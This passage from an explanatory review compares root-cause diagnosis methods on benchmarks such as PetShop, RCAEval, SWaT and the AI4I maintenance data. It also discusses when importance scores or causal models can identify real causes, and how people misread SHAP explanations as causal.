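| Varying, latency | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Varying, availability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All faults, top 3 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| All faults, top 1 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

The methods that use the graph mostly had the best top-3 recall. CIRCA had a perfect score in four of the six settings, but it found none of the 12 availability faults under heavy traffic. Hardt and colleagues suggest that the counterfactual method did badly on availability because availability hardly changes during normal operation, which leaves little variation from which to learn the equations. This could also explain CIRCA's result, because CIRCA fits regressions to the same normal records and availability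 varied least under heavy traffic. The standard deviation was 0.23 percentage points under heavy traffic, compared with 0.95 under varying traffic and 2.48 under light traffic. The graph walk, which only has to recognize abnormal readings, found all 12 faults.

No method without the graph beat correlation in any setting, although RCD equaled it under varying traffic. Correlation also had the best top-1 recall of all six methods, ranking the true component first for 44 of the 68 faults, against 37 for the graph walk and 26 for CIRCA. The graph walk beat correlation only on latency faults under light and varying traffic.

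Hardt and colleagues offer two possible reasons for this result. Estimating a correlation takes less data than learning a graph or a set of equations, and each failure provided only a few readings. The website's structure may also have helped, because the customers' page is last in the causal chain, so no component can be a symptom of its failure. According to Hardt and colleagues, the page also shares no common cause with another component. Ranking by correlation therefore did not require separating causes from symptoms or from variables with a shared cause. The motor would be a similar test if it had no alarms.

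All the methods also returned root causes when Hardt and colleagues ran them on normal records. An engineer would therefore need other evidence that a failure had occurred before using one of them. Hardt and colleagues suggest ignoring scores below a threshold as a first step, but they did not solve the problem.

### Tests with unrelated anomalies

Nagalapatti and colleagues used PetShop's latency faults to test IDI, their method that looks for an abnormal variable with normal causes and then estimates whether repairing it would have prevented the failure. They also reran several of the older methods, and their figures differ from those of Hardt and colleagues. Each cell in the table below gives top-1 recall, first from Nagalapatti and colleagues and then from Hardt and colleagues.

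| Method | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | Varying traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDI | 0.90 / – | 0.90 / – | 1.00 / – |
| Graph walk | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.90 / 0.57 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| CIRCA | 0.60 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.75 |
| Correlation | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.50 / 0.62 |
| Counterfactual | 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.00 / 0.38 |

PetShop has 14 latency faults under light traffic, 14 under heavy traffic and 8 under varying traffic, and the second figures are all multiples of 1/14 or 1/8. The first figures are multiples of 1/10 or 1/6, which suggests that Nagalapatti and colleagues scored only 10, 10 and 6 of the faults. Under heavy traffic, their graph walk would then have been right about 9 of 10 faults, but the earlier one was right about only 8 of all 14, so the number of faults scored cannot be the only difference. The settings of the methods probably differed as well.

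If these counts are right, IDI ranked the true component first for 24 of 26 faults and the graph walk for 23, so testing the repair located one more fault than following the graph alone. IDI's advantage depended on the threshold for calling a reading abnormal. The comparison used a threshold of 5, at which the graph walk did best. At 3 or 7, the graph walk's average recall across the three kinds of traffic fell from 0.90 to 0.80, while IDI's stayed at 0.93. At 2, both scored 0.73.

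Nagalapatti and colleagues also replaced IDI's usual estimates of the repair with counterfactual ones. Recall fell to 0.70 under light and heavy traffic but stayed at 1.00 under varying traffic. This was still much better than the ordinary counterfactual method, which considers every component instead of only abnormal components whose causes are normal. Narrowing the candidates therefore mattered more than how the repair was estimated.

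Their second test used simulated systems with random causal graphs. Besides the true fault, they created anomalies in variables that had little effect on the outcome, to see whether these would mislead methods that do not test the repair. The table gives top-1 recall over ten runs with one true root cause.

| Equations in the simulated system | IDI | Counterfactual | CIRCA | Graph walk | Correlation |
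|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Nonlinear, with added noise | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Nonlinear, with noise inside the equation | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The graph walk usually ranked the true cause in its top three, with top-3 recall of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.80. However, an unrelated anomaly can also be an abnormal variable with normal causes, so the walk has no basis for ranking the true cause above it. The counterfactual method did well only when the equations were linear, because nonlinear equations fitted to normal data became inaccurate during a failure.

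Correlation never ranked the cause among its first three suggestions. Nagalapatti and colleagues explain that a root cause makes all the variables downstream of it correlate with the outcome. Another possible reason is that each simulated failure provided only one abnormal reading of each variable, which is not enough to calculate a correlation. PetShop's correlation method used several readings from each failure. The zeros therefore show that correlation can fail completely, but not how much of its failure came from the unrelated anomalies.

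IDI did worse than the counterfactual method when the simulated systems had linear equations and could have several root causes on the same path to the outcome, like the motor with both a blocked filter and a broken fan. Its top-1 recall was 0.57, against 0.83 for the counterfactual method. With nonlinear equations and added noise instead, IDI was ahead again, with 0.53 against 0.33.

### Methods that have to learn the graph

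Engineers often have no causal graph to give a diagnosis method. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) compared 21 diagnosis methods, most of which learn a graph from the data and then search it for the root cause. The comparison also included a method that picks a component at random.

The researchers planted faults in three demonstration systems: Online Boutique (12 services), Sock Shop (15 services) and Train Ticket (64 services). The faults were an overloaded processor, a memory leak, heavy disk use, network delay and lost data packets. They planted each fault in five services of each system.

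Many of the methods that learn a graph did no better than random choice, or only slightly better. The graphs themselves were poor when Pham and colleagues tested nine ways of learning them on simulated data. Each method received a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and none scored above 0.54, even with ten variables. With 50 variables, the widely used Peter-Clark algorithm scored 0.38 on one set of simulated data, and 0.47 when the direction of the arrows did not count.

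Two methods that use no graph did best on the demonstration systems. NSigma ranks measurements by how many standard deviations they moved from normal. Pham and colleagues' BARO does much the same with medians and quartiles, which are less sensitive to stray readings. The table averages top-1 to top-5 recall over the five types of fault.

| Method | Online Boutique | Train Ticket | Train Ticket, start of failure set one minute late |
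|---|---|---|---|
| BARO | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| NSigma | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| CIRCA | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| RCD | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The last column shows the results when Pham and colleagues gave the methods a failure start time that was one minute too late. The methods then treated a minute of abnormal readings as normal, and NSigma and CIRCA became useless on Train Ticket. Alarms in operation are often late, so a test that supplies the exact start time can make a method look more reliable than it is.

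These results do not contradict CIRCA's high scores on PetShop, where it was given the causal graph. In this comparison, it had to learn one with the Peter-Clark algorithm.

The type of fault probably helped BARO and NSigma. A processor overload planted in one service raises that service's processor use far above normal, while its effects elsewhere tend to be weaker. Janzing and colleagues proved that an outlier is unlikely to cause a much stronger one, so the largest deviation is often a good guess at the cause.

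The methods ranked differently on other kinds of planted fault. Pham and colleagues also used simulated data from a program by RCD's developers. Every variable in these data takes whole-number values from 0 to 5, and a fault changes how one variable depends on its causes, which need not produce extreme values. With ten variables, RCD scored 0.89 and BARO 0.22, below the 0.30 for random choice. On data from a program by CIRCA's developers, in which a fault disturbs a variable's noise term, BARO scored 0.92 and RCD 0.28. Developers who write their own simulation can easily choose faults that suit their method without intending to.

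*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026) updates this work with RCAEval, a public collection of 735 planted failures from the same three systems. The failures cover 11 types of fault, five of them programming mistakes such as a missing function call. On 90 Train Ticket failures from overloaded resources and network problems, BARO had a top-1 recall of 0.67, compared with 0.32 for CIRCA and 0.09 for RCD. TraceRCA, which uses records of individual requests passing through the system, scored 0.66.

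In all these scores, a diagnosis is correct if it names the right service. An engineer also needs to know what is wrong with that service. The ranking of the methods changed again when Pham required them to identify the exact measurement, such as the processor use of the service that handles orders. BARO put the right measurement first in 9% of the Online Boutique failures and 7% of the Sock Shop failures, while CIRCA did so in 38% and 50%. On Train Ticket, however, BARO was right in 40% of failures and CIRCA in 1%.

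### Shapley scores against causal methods

None of these comparisons included ordinary SHAP scores. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested them against causal methods in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. They used two data sets: SWaT, from 51 sensors in a small water treatment plant that researchers deliberately attacked, and MSDS, from a distributed computer system.

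They first trained a detector on normal records to measure how unusual a sequence of 50 consecutive readings is. They then used Kernel SHAP to divide the detector's output among the sensors. This differs slightly from the motor example, where the predictor learned from past failures, but the shortcut of treating the sensor with the highest score as the suspected cause is the same.

Mishra and colleagues also tested ShaTS, a version of the Shapley value for data recorded over time, and three causal methods, CIRCA, RCD and AERCA. Their own method replaces one sensor's readings with readings from similar normal periods and measures how far the detector's output falls. The table gives top-3 recall. For their own method, it shows the better of two versions on each data set.

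| Method | SWaT | MSDS |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.055 | 0.311 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.915 |
| RCD | 0.000 | 0.573 |
| CIRCA | 0.000 | 0.860 |
| AERCA | 0.290 | 0.908 |
| Mishra and colleagues' method | 0.537 | 0.956 |

Kernel SHAP did about as well as guessing. Picking three of SWaT's 51 sensors at random would give an expected recall of 3/51, or 0.059. On MSDS, every method had a recall of exactly 1 for its first ten suggestions, which suggests there were only ten candidates. If so, picking three at random would give an expected recall of 0.30.

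A model can be very good at detecting anomalies while its SHAP scores give almost no help in finding the cause. Mishra and colleagues tested five kinds of detector on SWaT, and all of them did well, scoring between 0.93 and 0.98 on a scale that combines false alarms and missed anomalies. Kernel SHAP's top-3 recall stayed between 0.04 and 0.10 for all five, so poor detection does not explain the low recall.

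Mishra and colleagues blame the way such scores are calculated. Readings are replaced without regard to the other sensors, which creates combinations the plant would never produce. This is the same problem as with the "never married" husband in the census data. Their method avoids it by taking replacements from periods when the other sensors had similar readings.

ShaTS, which uses Shapley scores and no causal graph, did best in the test, although its developers also ran the comparison. It beat all three causal methods on both data sets, but its lead over AERCA was wide on SWaT and less than one percentage point on MSDS. RCD and CIRCA did worse than Kernel SHAP on SWaT, where they never had a true cause among their first three suggestions. The test therefore does not show that causal methods are better than Shapley scores in general.

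### From planted faults to real failures

High recall on planted faults doesn't show how well a method will work in operation, because researchers choose the faults. Hardt and colleagues adjusted theirs until the effect on the customers' page was noticeable. They included common problems such as memory leaks but do not consider the mix representative. A method that finds 90% of such faults could find a higher or a much lower share of the failures at a particular company.

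In these tests, the true cause is always inside the system that the methods search. A real failure may begin with something nobody measures, such as a fault at an outside supplier, and then even the best ranking of the measured variables would put the wrong one first. PetShop also has only one root cause per failure, so it can't be used to test how well a method works when there are two.

Simulated customers do not react to failures as people do. Hardt and colleagues point out that real customers may reload a slow page or give up, which changes the traffic and affects the whole system. The slow page is then both an effect and a cause. The causal methods in these tests assume a graph without loops, so they might do worse on a real website than on PetShop.

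Pham tested five methods on ten failures whose root causes engineers had confirmed. The failures came from an internet company's production system with more than 50 million users. BARO ranked the root cause first in seven cases, CIRCA in two and RCD in one. TORAI, another of Pham's methods, ranked it first in six cases and in the top three in all ten. TORAI groups services by how abnormal they are, then looks for causal links within each group, whereas CIRCA again had to learn a graph from all the measurements at once. With only ten failures, the difference between BARO and TORAI could easily be chance.

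## When can a score or a causal model be trusted to name the cause?

Tests with planted faults measure how often a method identifies the known cause. An engineer diagnosing a new failure does not know the cause, so they have to judge whether the method's assumptions hold for that system.

### When a score matches a real effect

An analyst can read an importance score as a causal effect if the input varies independently of the other inputs and of every unmeasured cause of the outcome, and is not a symptom. The regional economy in the subscription example meets these conditions because the simulation draws it at random. To check part of this from the data, Dillon and colleagues grouped the inputs by how much their information about renewal overlapped, and the economy stood apart from all the others. The data could not rule out an unmeasured common cause, so ruling one out requires knowledge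 of the business.

Few inputs vary this independently unless somebody has experimented with them. For example, older machines in a factory may also run hotter and get more maintenance. But if the factory assigned two greases to its machines at random, the choice of grease would meet the conditions.

Some analyses allow the inputs to be correlated. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input changes and the others keep their recorded values. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites a proof that this plot estimates a causal effect if the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion. This criterion requires the other inputs to block every path to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the plotted input, and none of them can be an effect of that input. An analyst plotting the effect of the motor's temperature would therefore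 have to leave out the alarms, and would need a causal graph to know that the alarms are an effect of the temperature.

A cause's effect can also be credited to its mediators, as the worn pump's was to leakage. In the subscription simulation, the predictor attributed most of the effect of sales calls to the other customer interactions they lead to. When Dillon and colleagues trained a predictor on sales calls alone, its scores came closer to the true effect. This worked because nothing else in the simulation affects the number of sales calls.

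### Adjusting for measured causes

If an input has confounders but the data include them, double machine learning can estimate its effect. For ad spend, it has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict ad spend from the possible confounders, which are inputs that ad spend does not affect.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same inputs.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and test whether the leftover ad spend predicts the leftover renewal.

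Suppose the models predict that a customer will receive 0.60 units of advertising and has a 70% chance of renewing. The customer receives 0.65 units and renews. Counting a renewal as 1, the actual values exceed the predictions by 0.05 and 0.30. If advertising worked, customers who received more of it than predicted would tend to renew more often than predicted. Dillon and colleagues found no evidence of this (p = 0.85). If ads had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85% of the time.

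That is the right answer here, but a high p-value does not prove that an effect is zero. The method uses only the variation in ad spend that remains after accounting for usage and recent upgrades, and little remains because those two almost determine ad spend.

The estimate also depends on which inputs the analyst adjusts for. Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to include an input when in doubt, since adjusting for too many tends to hide real effects, while adjusting for too few tends to produce false ones. In a diagnosis, however, hiding an effect can mean missing the cause. In the motor, each unit of filter blockage reduces output by one unit, but the estimated reduction falls to 0.11 if the analyst adjusts for the alarms, because the alarms already indicate most of the lost output.

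An input that introduces bias in this way is called a bad control. *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021) reports simulations in which double machine learning beat a simpler method only when there were no bad controls. Long lists of automatically chosen inputs are more likely to contain one.

No choice of controls helps if the confounder was never measured. Double machine learning wrongly estimated that the discount had a large negative effect on renewal, because none of the seven inputs it adjusted for measures the customer's need for the product. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) points out that researchers cannot use the data to test directly for a missing confounder or a bad control, so they have to argue from what they know about the subject.

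Even very detailed data may not be enough to identify a cause. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) compared double machine learning with 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook. For the machine learning estimates, they set aside the randomized control groups and compared people who saw an ad with people who could have seen it but did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user.

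| Outcome | Median increase in the experiments | Median estimate from double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | 29% | 83% |
| Items added to a shopping cart | 18% | 58% |
| Purchases | 5% | 24% |

Facebook's system decides who sees an ad partly by estimating who will respond, and the stored data do not fully record how it made each choice. Gordon and colleagues therefore blame the data more than the method.

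### When the causal graph is wrong

Methods that start from a causal graph depend on assumptions that are just as hard to check. Zhou and colleagues tested the method that replaces old mechanisms with new ones and divides the change in an outcome among them. They simulated a shop where the average price affects page views, both affect the conversion rate (the share of views that end in a sale), and all three affect revenue.

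The method found the true causes in the right order when it had the correct graph and 100 records from each period, even when the relationships between the variables were weak. It did not do so with only 30 records, about a month of daily data.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the method a graph with arrows pointing the wrong way. The method attributed the change to variables whose mechanisms had not changed, and it made this mistake more often than a simple accounting formula that uses no causal graph. Statistical tests could not have exposed the error, because they check whether variables that should be independent according to the graph really are, and this graph linked every pair.

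A graph with missing arrows also led the method to wrong results when price and page views had both changed. This graph did have testable implications, but the software's built-in test failed to reject it. The missing arrows did no harm when only the conversion rate had changed, because nothing upstream of it had changed.

Missing links in a causal graph tend to make the list of possible causes too long, and extra links can make it too short. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three variables, W, X and Z, where faults act on W and X. With the correct graph, those two faults explain the data. If a link is missing, the method may need a third fault, in Z, to explain a change that came through that link. With extra links, a fault in W alone may seem to explain the data.

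Missing links in a causal graph can do more damage than false ones. Rahman and colleagues' method found exactly the right set of causes in 84% to 88% of simulated cases when given the correct graph. The rate was 84% when they added 50% more links, all false, and 76% when they instead deleted half of the correct links.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) reports a similar pattern in data from a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal graph is known. With the correct graph, their method found 87% of the root causes of medium-strength disturbances. Adding 20 false links made almost no difference, but deleting 20 links lowered that share by 15 percentage points, and reversing 20 lowered it by 14.

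A graph learned from data may not be good enough for this method. When Suhr and colleagues used an algorithm to learn the light tunnel's graph, only 10% to 14% of the arrows it proposed were correct. For strong disturbances, SHAP scores did better than their method with the learned graph, and about as well as their method with the true one. Suhr and colleagues suggest that SHAP did well partly because no causal chain in the device has more than two steps, so ignoring how a disturbance spreads makes little difference.

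### Which change came first?

Zhou and colleagues propose using only the order they read from the causal graph, instead of Shapley's average over all orders. For example, if price affects sales, price comes first. Their remedy starts from the accounting formula that businesses already use and adds causal links only where the evidence for them is strong.

Suppose a shop sells 100 units at $10, for revenue of $1,000. It raises the price to $12 and sells 90 units, so revenue rises by $80 to $1,080. In the old records, each extra dollar on the price reduced sales by 10 units, so the shop should have sold only 80 units at $12. Demand must have risen by 10 units for some other reason. Zhou and colleagues calculate the contribution of this change in demand as

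(n₁ − f₀(p₁)) · p₁

where n₁ is the new number of units sold, p₁ is the new price, and f₀ is the old relationship between price and sales. With daily data, they average this over the days. Here the result is (90 − 80) × $12 = $120, and the remaining −$40 belongs to the price.

| Method | Change in units sold or demand | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting formula | −$120 | +$200 |
| Shapley's rule with the causal graph | +$110 | −$30 |
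| Zhou and colleagues' method | +$120 | −$40 |

The accounting formula is misleading because it counts the sales lost to the higher price as a separate problem. A manager who relied on it might raise the price again. The other two methods give similar answers.

In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the accounting formula identified sales as a cause when only the price had changed, and the new method corrected this error. When both had changed, the new method also came closer than Shapley's rule to the true contributions. However, they define the true contributions as those calculated by changing the price first, so the new method's advantage over Shapley's rule follows largely from that definition. In the shop, demand could have risen a month before the price changed.

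The online store uses the method for more than 130 business measures. One analysis with two added causal links took 1.6 seconds on a laptop, about 400 times faster than the full causal model. Zhou and colleagues consider a month of daily data enough. The answer still depends on whether the added links are correct, and the method cannot include a cause that does not fit into an accounting formula.

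### Diagnosis without a graph

One failure reading and a set of normal records are sometimes enough to produce a short list of possible causes, even without a causal graph. The method in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) also works when the causes form a loop, as when customers reload a slow page and slow it further.

The method is equivalent to predicting each variable from all the others, using relationships from normal operation. A variable is a suspect if its reading is far from this prediction and also abnormal in itself. In the motor failure with every reading at 3, the other readings predict a filter blockage of 1.5. The actual blockage is 1.5 higher than that, about twice the usual prediction error. The temperature, lost output and alarms match their predictions exactly, so the filter is the only suspect.

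The motor's normal records are not enough to determine which way the arrows in the causal model point. The failure reading helps because a disturbance spreads to every later variable in the chain but not to earlier ones.

Schkoda and Janzing proved that the list contains the true root causes. The only other variables it can contain are direct causes of a root cause that the root cause also affects through a loop. If there are no loops or hidden variables, and only one root cause, the list therefore contains only that cause. The proof assumes that the disturbance is strong, the relationships are linear, and everything except the root cause still behaves as it normally does. If a severe blockage of 4 heats the motor to 10, more than the normal relationship predicts, the method wrongly identifies the temperature as the root cause.

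In simulations, the method did better than ranking variables by how abnormal they were, especially when there were loops. It also did clearly better on gene activity data from 57 patients with inherited diseases. The two approaches performed about equally well on most of the other real and simulated benchmarks, including PetShop.

Hidden common causes make it harder to identify the cause of a failure. Rahman and colleagues show that even with the correct graph, the same data may fit a fault in one variable or faults in two. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (Caetano, Arone and Maciel, 2026) proposes a method that learns which links are certain and which are doubtful. Where the data do not determine the size of an effect, the method calculates the range of possible sizes and uses it to rank the candidate causes.

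Caetano and colleagues tested the method on simulated blackouts in a power grid with 41 lines, where it had to find the line that failed first. It ranked the right line first in 43% of cases and in the top three in 79%, compared with 21% and 43% for the best rivals. On a smaller grid, it ranked the right line first only slightly more often than the best rival, at 48% against 46%. All the methods became less accurate when the researchers added hidden common causes to other simulations.

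### A faulty sensor or a faulty process

An abnormal reading may come from a real fault or a broken sensor. Suhr and colleagues tell them apart by checking whether the abnormality spreads. If the motor's temperature reads 3 but the filter, output and alarms are normal, the thermometer is probably wrong. If the output has also fallen by about 3, the motor is probably hot.

The method compares how well each explanation fits the readings and favors explanations with fewer faults. If the temperature really were 3, normal output would require a second fault that happened to cancel the effect of the heat, whereas a broken thermometer alone would explain all the readings.

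One test of the method used 5,000 New York taxi trips. One record gave a distance of 9.4 miles, but the trip lasted 12 seconds, cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began. The method correctly treated the distance as a recording error. Another trip of 1.8 miles cost $52, and the total charge was consistent with that fare. The method identified a real change in how the fare was set. The record showed that the driver had used the flat rate for Kennedy Airport, so an unusual process is not always a fault.

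The method cannot make this distinction for a variable with no measured effects, such as the motor's alarms, however much data there is. It also assumes that a wrong reading changes nothing else. If a broken thermometer makes a thermostat turn off the cooling, the error spreads through the machine like a real fault.

### What a repair or a trial can settle

A randomized trial removes the need to know the confounders. If a factory chooses at random which motors get a new filter, neither the age of a motor nor anything unmeasured can influence the choice. Random assignment deletes every arrow into the treatment, as the do-operation does in a causal model. When a full trial is impossible, Dillon and colleagues suggest looking for partial substitutes. For example, a factory that introduces a new grease in one hall at a time can compare the change in failures in the halls that have it with the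 change in the halls that don't have it yet.

Trials can overturn a treatment that targets a good predictor. After a heart attack, premature heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* says that doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats without evidence that doing so prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then assigned 755 patients to one of two such drugs and 743 to a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of 10 months. Patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of death and 3.6 times its risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm.

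The trial showed whether patients should take these drugs, which was what mattered to them. It did not prove that the early beats are harmless, since the drugs could have caused deaths in other ways. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also argues that doctors have applied the result too widely, to patients with heart conditions the trial did not study.

A repair tests a single machine, and its success can be misleading. If a motor works again after a mechanic cleans the filter, it may only have needed time to cool down. The mechanic can check by putting the blocked filter back, if that is safe, and seeing whether the output falls again. If it does, this shows only that the blockage is enough to reduce the output now. Cleaning the filter might not have fixed the original failure if another fault was also present then and has since disappeared.

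## What happens when engineers and doctors read scores as causes?

Some published studies go straight from importance scores to advice. In *Research on Milling Machine Predictive Maintenance Based on Machine Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared eight predictors for a milling machine, which cuts material with a rotating tool, and computed SHAP scores for the best one. They concluded that process temperature, torque (the turning force on the tool) and rotational speed are "the key factors affecting failure", and that knowing this helps engineers choose safer settings.

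Readers can check this conclusion because the data are 10,000 simulated records, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *AI4I 2020 Predictive Maintenance Dataset* (2020) gives the rules that generated the failures.

| Type of failure | Rule | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Tool wear | The tool fails at a random point between 200 and 240 minutes of use | 51 |
| Heat dissipation | The process is less than 8.6 K warmer than the air, and speed is below 1,380 rpm | 115 |
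| Power | Torque × speed is below 3,500 W or above 9,000 W | 95 |
| Overstrain | Tool wear × torque exceeds a limit that depends on the product's quality grade | 98 |
| Random | 0.1% chance, whatever the settings | 5 |

A record counts as a machine failure if at least one of these types occurs.

Zhao and colleagues found that machine failure correlated with heat dissipation failure (0.58), overstrain (0.53) and power failure (0.52), and called these three its "main causes". But each is by definition a type of machine failure, so it had to correlate with machine failure. The size of each correlation depends only on how common that type is. If 3.4% of all records are failures, which fits the counts above allowing for some records having two types, the counts alone give correlations of 0.58, 0.53 and 0.52, so the correlations add no information to the counts.

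Heat dissipation failure was also one of the predictor's inputs and had a strongly positive SHAP score. Including it is label leakage, like using the diagnosis codes that identified hospital deaths.

Among the machine's measurements, SHAP ranked process temperature first, followed by torque, speed and tool wear. The rules support the last three, since each appears in two rules. Process temperature appears in only one, where only its difference from the air temperature matters.

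The direction of the effect is also wrong. Zhao and colleagues report that a hotter process raised the predicted risk, and suggest inadequate cooling as a reason. But suppose the air is at 300 K, the process is at 309 K and the tool turns at 1,300 rpm. The 9 K difference between air and process is large enough to prevent a heat dissipation failure. Cooling the process to 308 K would reduce the difference to 8 K and cause a failure.

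The scores may not describe a predictor of failure. The best predictor had a mean squared error of 0.896 and explained 77.4% of the variation, so the variance of whatever it predicted was 0.896 / (1 − 0.774), or about 4. A failure label, which is always 0 or 1, cannot have a variance above 0.25. Air temperature has a standard deviation of 2 K, so its variance is 4. Its correlation with process temperature is 0.88, so process temperature alone can explain 77% of its variation. The predictor was probably estimating air temperature by mistake. If so, process temperature ranked first because the simulation calculates it from air temperature, and the ranking's agreement with the rules on the other three inputs is a coincidence.

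### Adding learned causal graphs

Zhao and colleagues used no causal model. Dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025) used causal graphs alongside SHAP in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*. They studied the Tennessee Eastman Process, the simulated chemical plant that Gravanis and colleagues used. They trained predictors to distinguish faults from normal operation, ranked the 52 variables by SHAP score, and retrained the predictors on the top-ranked variables.

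SHAP worked well for choosing inputs. With only SHAP's top ten variables, a neural network still caught about 89% of the faults, and the share of normal readings it correctly recognized rose from about 40% to about 53%.

Dos Santos and colleagues then ran five algorithms that learn causal graphs from data on these ten variables. The resulting graphs differed on where faults begin. In one, the chain started with the flow of liquid out of the stripper, a unit that purifies the product. In another, it started with the flow of cooling water to the reactor, and in a third, the stripper's temperature had the strongest direct effect.

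Dos Santos and colleagues emphasize instead that cooling and stripper variables were central in all five graphs, and that the graphs "align strikingly with SHAP's findings". Some of this agreement was inevitable. The algorithms received only variables that SHAP had already selected, so a cause with a low score could not appear in any graph.

The plant has 20 programmed faults, and the origin of 15 is public. Dos Santos and colleagues list the faults but do not check their graphs against the known origins. The two areas they name are plausible because six of the 15 faults begin in the cooling circuits and five in a feed that enters the stripper. But a change in that feed can't begin in the liquid leaving the stripper, where one graph put the start of the chain. The analysis also combined all the faults into one outcome, so a graph could not show which variable started a particular fault. The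 graphs gave engineers ideas about how faults might spread, but no evidence that the named variables cause them.

### How people read explanations

Few researchers have tested how people understand explanations of a predictor. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) bases the figure in its title on a search of Scopus, a large index of research papers.

In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), participants saw a bar chart of importance scores. Some assumed the scores were causal, and participants were also likely to use them to decide which features to act on first. The study was qualitative, so it does not show how common the mistake is.

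*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that measured how SHAP scores affected real decisions. At a public employment service in the European Union, 156 counselors judged whether newly unemployed people would still be out of work a year later. All the counselors saw a predictor's risk rating and could change it. Counselors in three randomly chosen job centers also saw the six inputs with the most relevant SHAP scores, while those in three other centers did not.

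The predictor associated a college degree with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while the counselors tended to believe the opposite. Wan and colleagues compared 5,728 cases that the predictor rated as high risk. When the degree was not among the six inputs, counselors who saw SHAP scores were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who did not. The gap was about 14 points when the degree was included.

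Wan and colleagues attribute this to "causal overattribution", meaning that the scores led counselors to focus on the degree and pay less attention to other relevant facts. But the researchers did not ask the counselors what they thought caused unemployment. Most of the additional loss came from cases where counselors changed the predictor's rating, so they may have been rejecting the explanation rather than believing it. The study covered only six job centers, so other differences between them could also have affected the result.

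*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) tested causal beliefs more directly, but with a different kind of explanation. Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some learned only that an AI system predicted he would earn less than £30,000. Others also read about a change that would have raised the prediction to at least £30,000, such as Tom owning an office plant. All participants then rated how well each of nine factors predicts salary, and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to earn more.

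In the first experiment, with 93 people, reading the explanations led people to recommend the factors to Tom more strongly than those who saw only the prediction did. It did not significantly raise their ratings of how predictive the factors were.

In the second experiment, with 271 people, some of the explanations came with a warning that the system learns correlations and that its explanations do not show what causes a higher salary. People who read the warning made weaker recommendations than those who read the explanations without it (p = .01), and about the same recommendations as people who saw no explanation.

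A warning may not always stop people from treating correlation as causation. *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020) reports two studies of people judging a computer system's answers. In the first, a simple warning made participants less likely to treat correlation as causation, but also less likely to agree with reasonable claims. In the second, all the answers were reasonable and the warning seemed to have no effect. Participants trusted the system more in that study, which may have led them to ignore the warning.

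None of these experiments tested a warning placed next to importance scores, or asked engineers or doctors to find the cause of a real failure. An importance score may be less misleading than a sentence about what would have happened if Tom had owned a plant, because that kind of sentence sounds like advice.

### Causal wording in published studies

The evidence is better on what researchers write. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME, another method of scoring inputs. Of these, 42.5% treated the scores as evidence about the real outcome instead of the prediction. For example, some studies recommended features because their scores were positive. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

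This count includes both causal claims and statements that a feature is associated with the outcome in the real world. Both people and a language model classified the papers, and the researchers resolved any disagreements.

Wang and colleagues also tested the scores on 81 simulated data sets, where a known formula calculated the outcome from the measured features. The scores often gave the right direction and order of importance on average, but they could be badly wrong even when the predictor was accurate. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main reason for these errors. The scores were more reliable when several equally accurate predictors produced similar scores, so an analyst can treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence in a diagnosis, where every good predictor may rely on the same symptom.

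The closest count for medicine covers observational studies in general, not just those that use SHAP. *Prediction or causality* examined 180 such studies from top journals in six medical fields and found that 46 (26%) confused prediction with causation. In studies that aimed to predict, the most common mistake was to interpret a predictor's inputs as causes. In studies that aimed to find causes, researchers often made the reverse mistake of choosing which variables to adjust for by how well they predicted the outcome.

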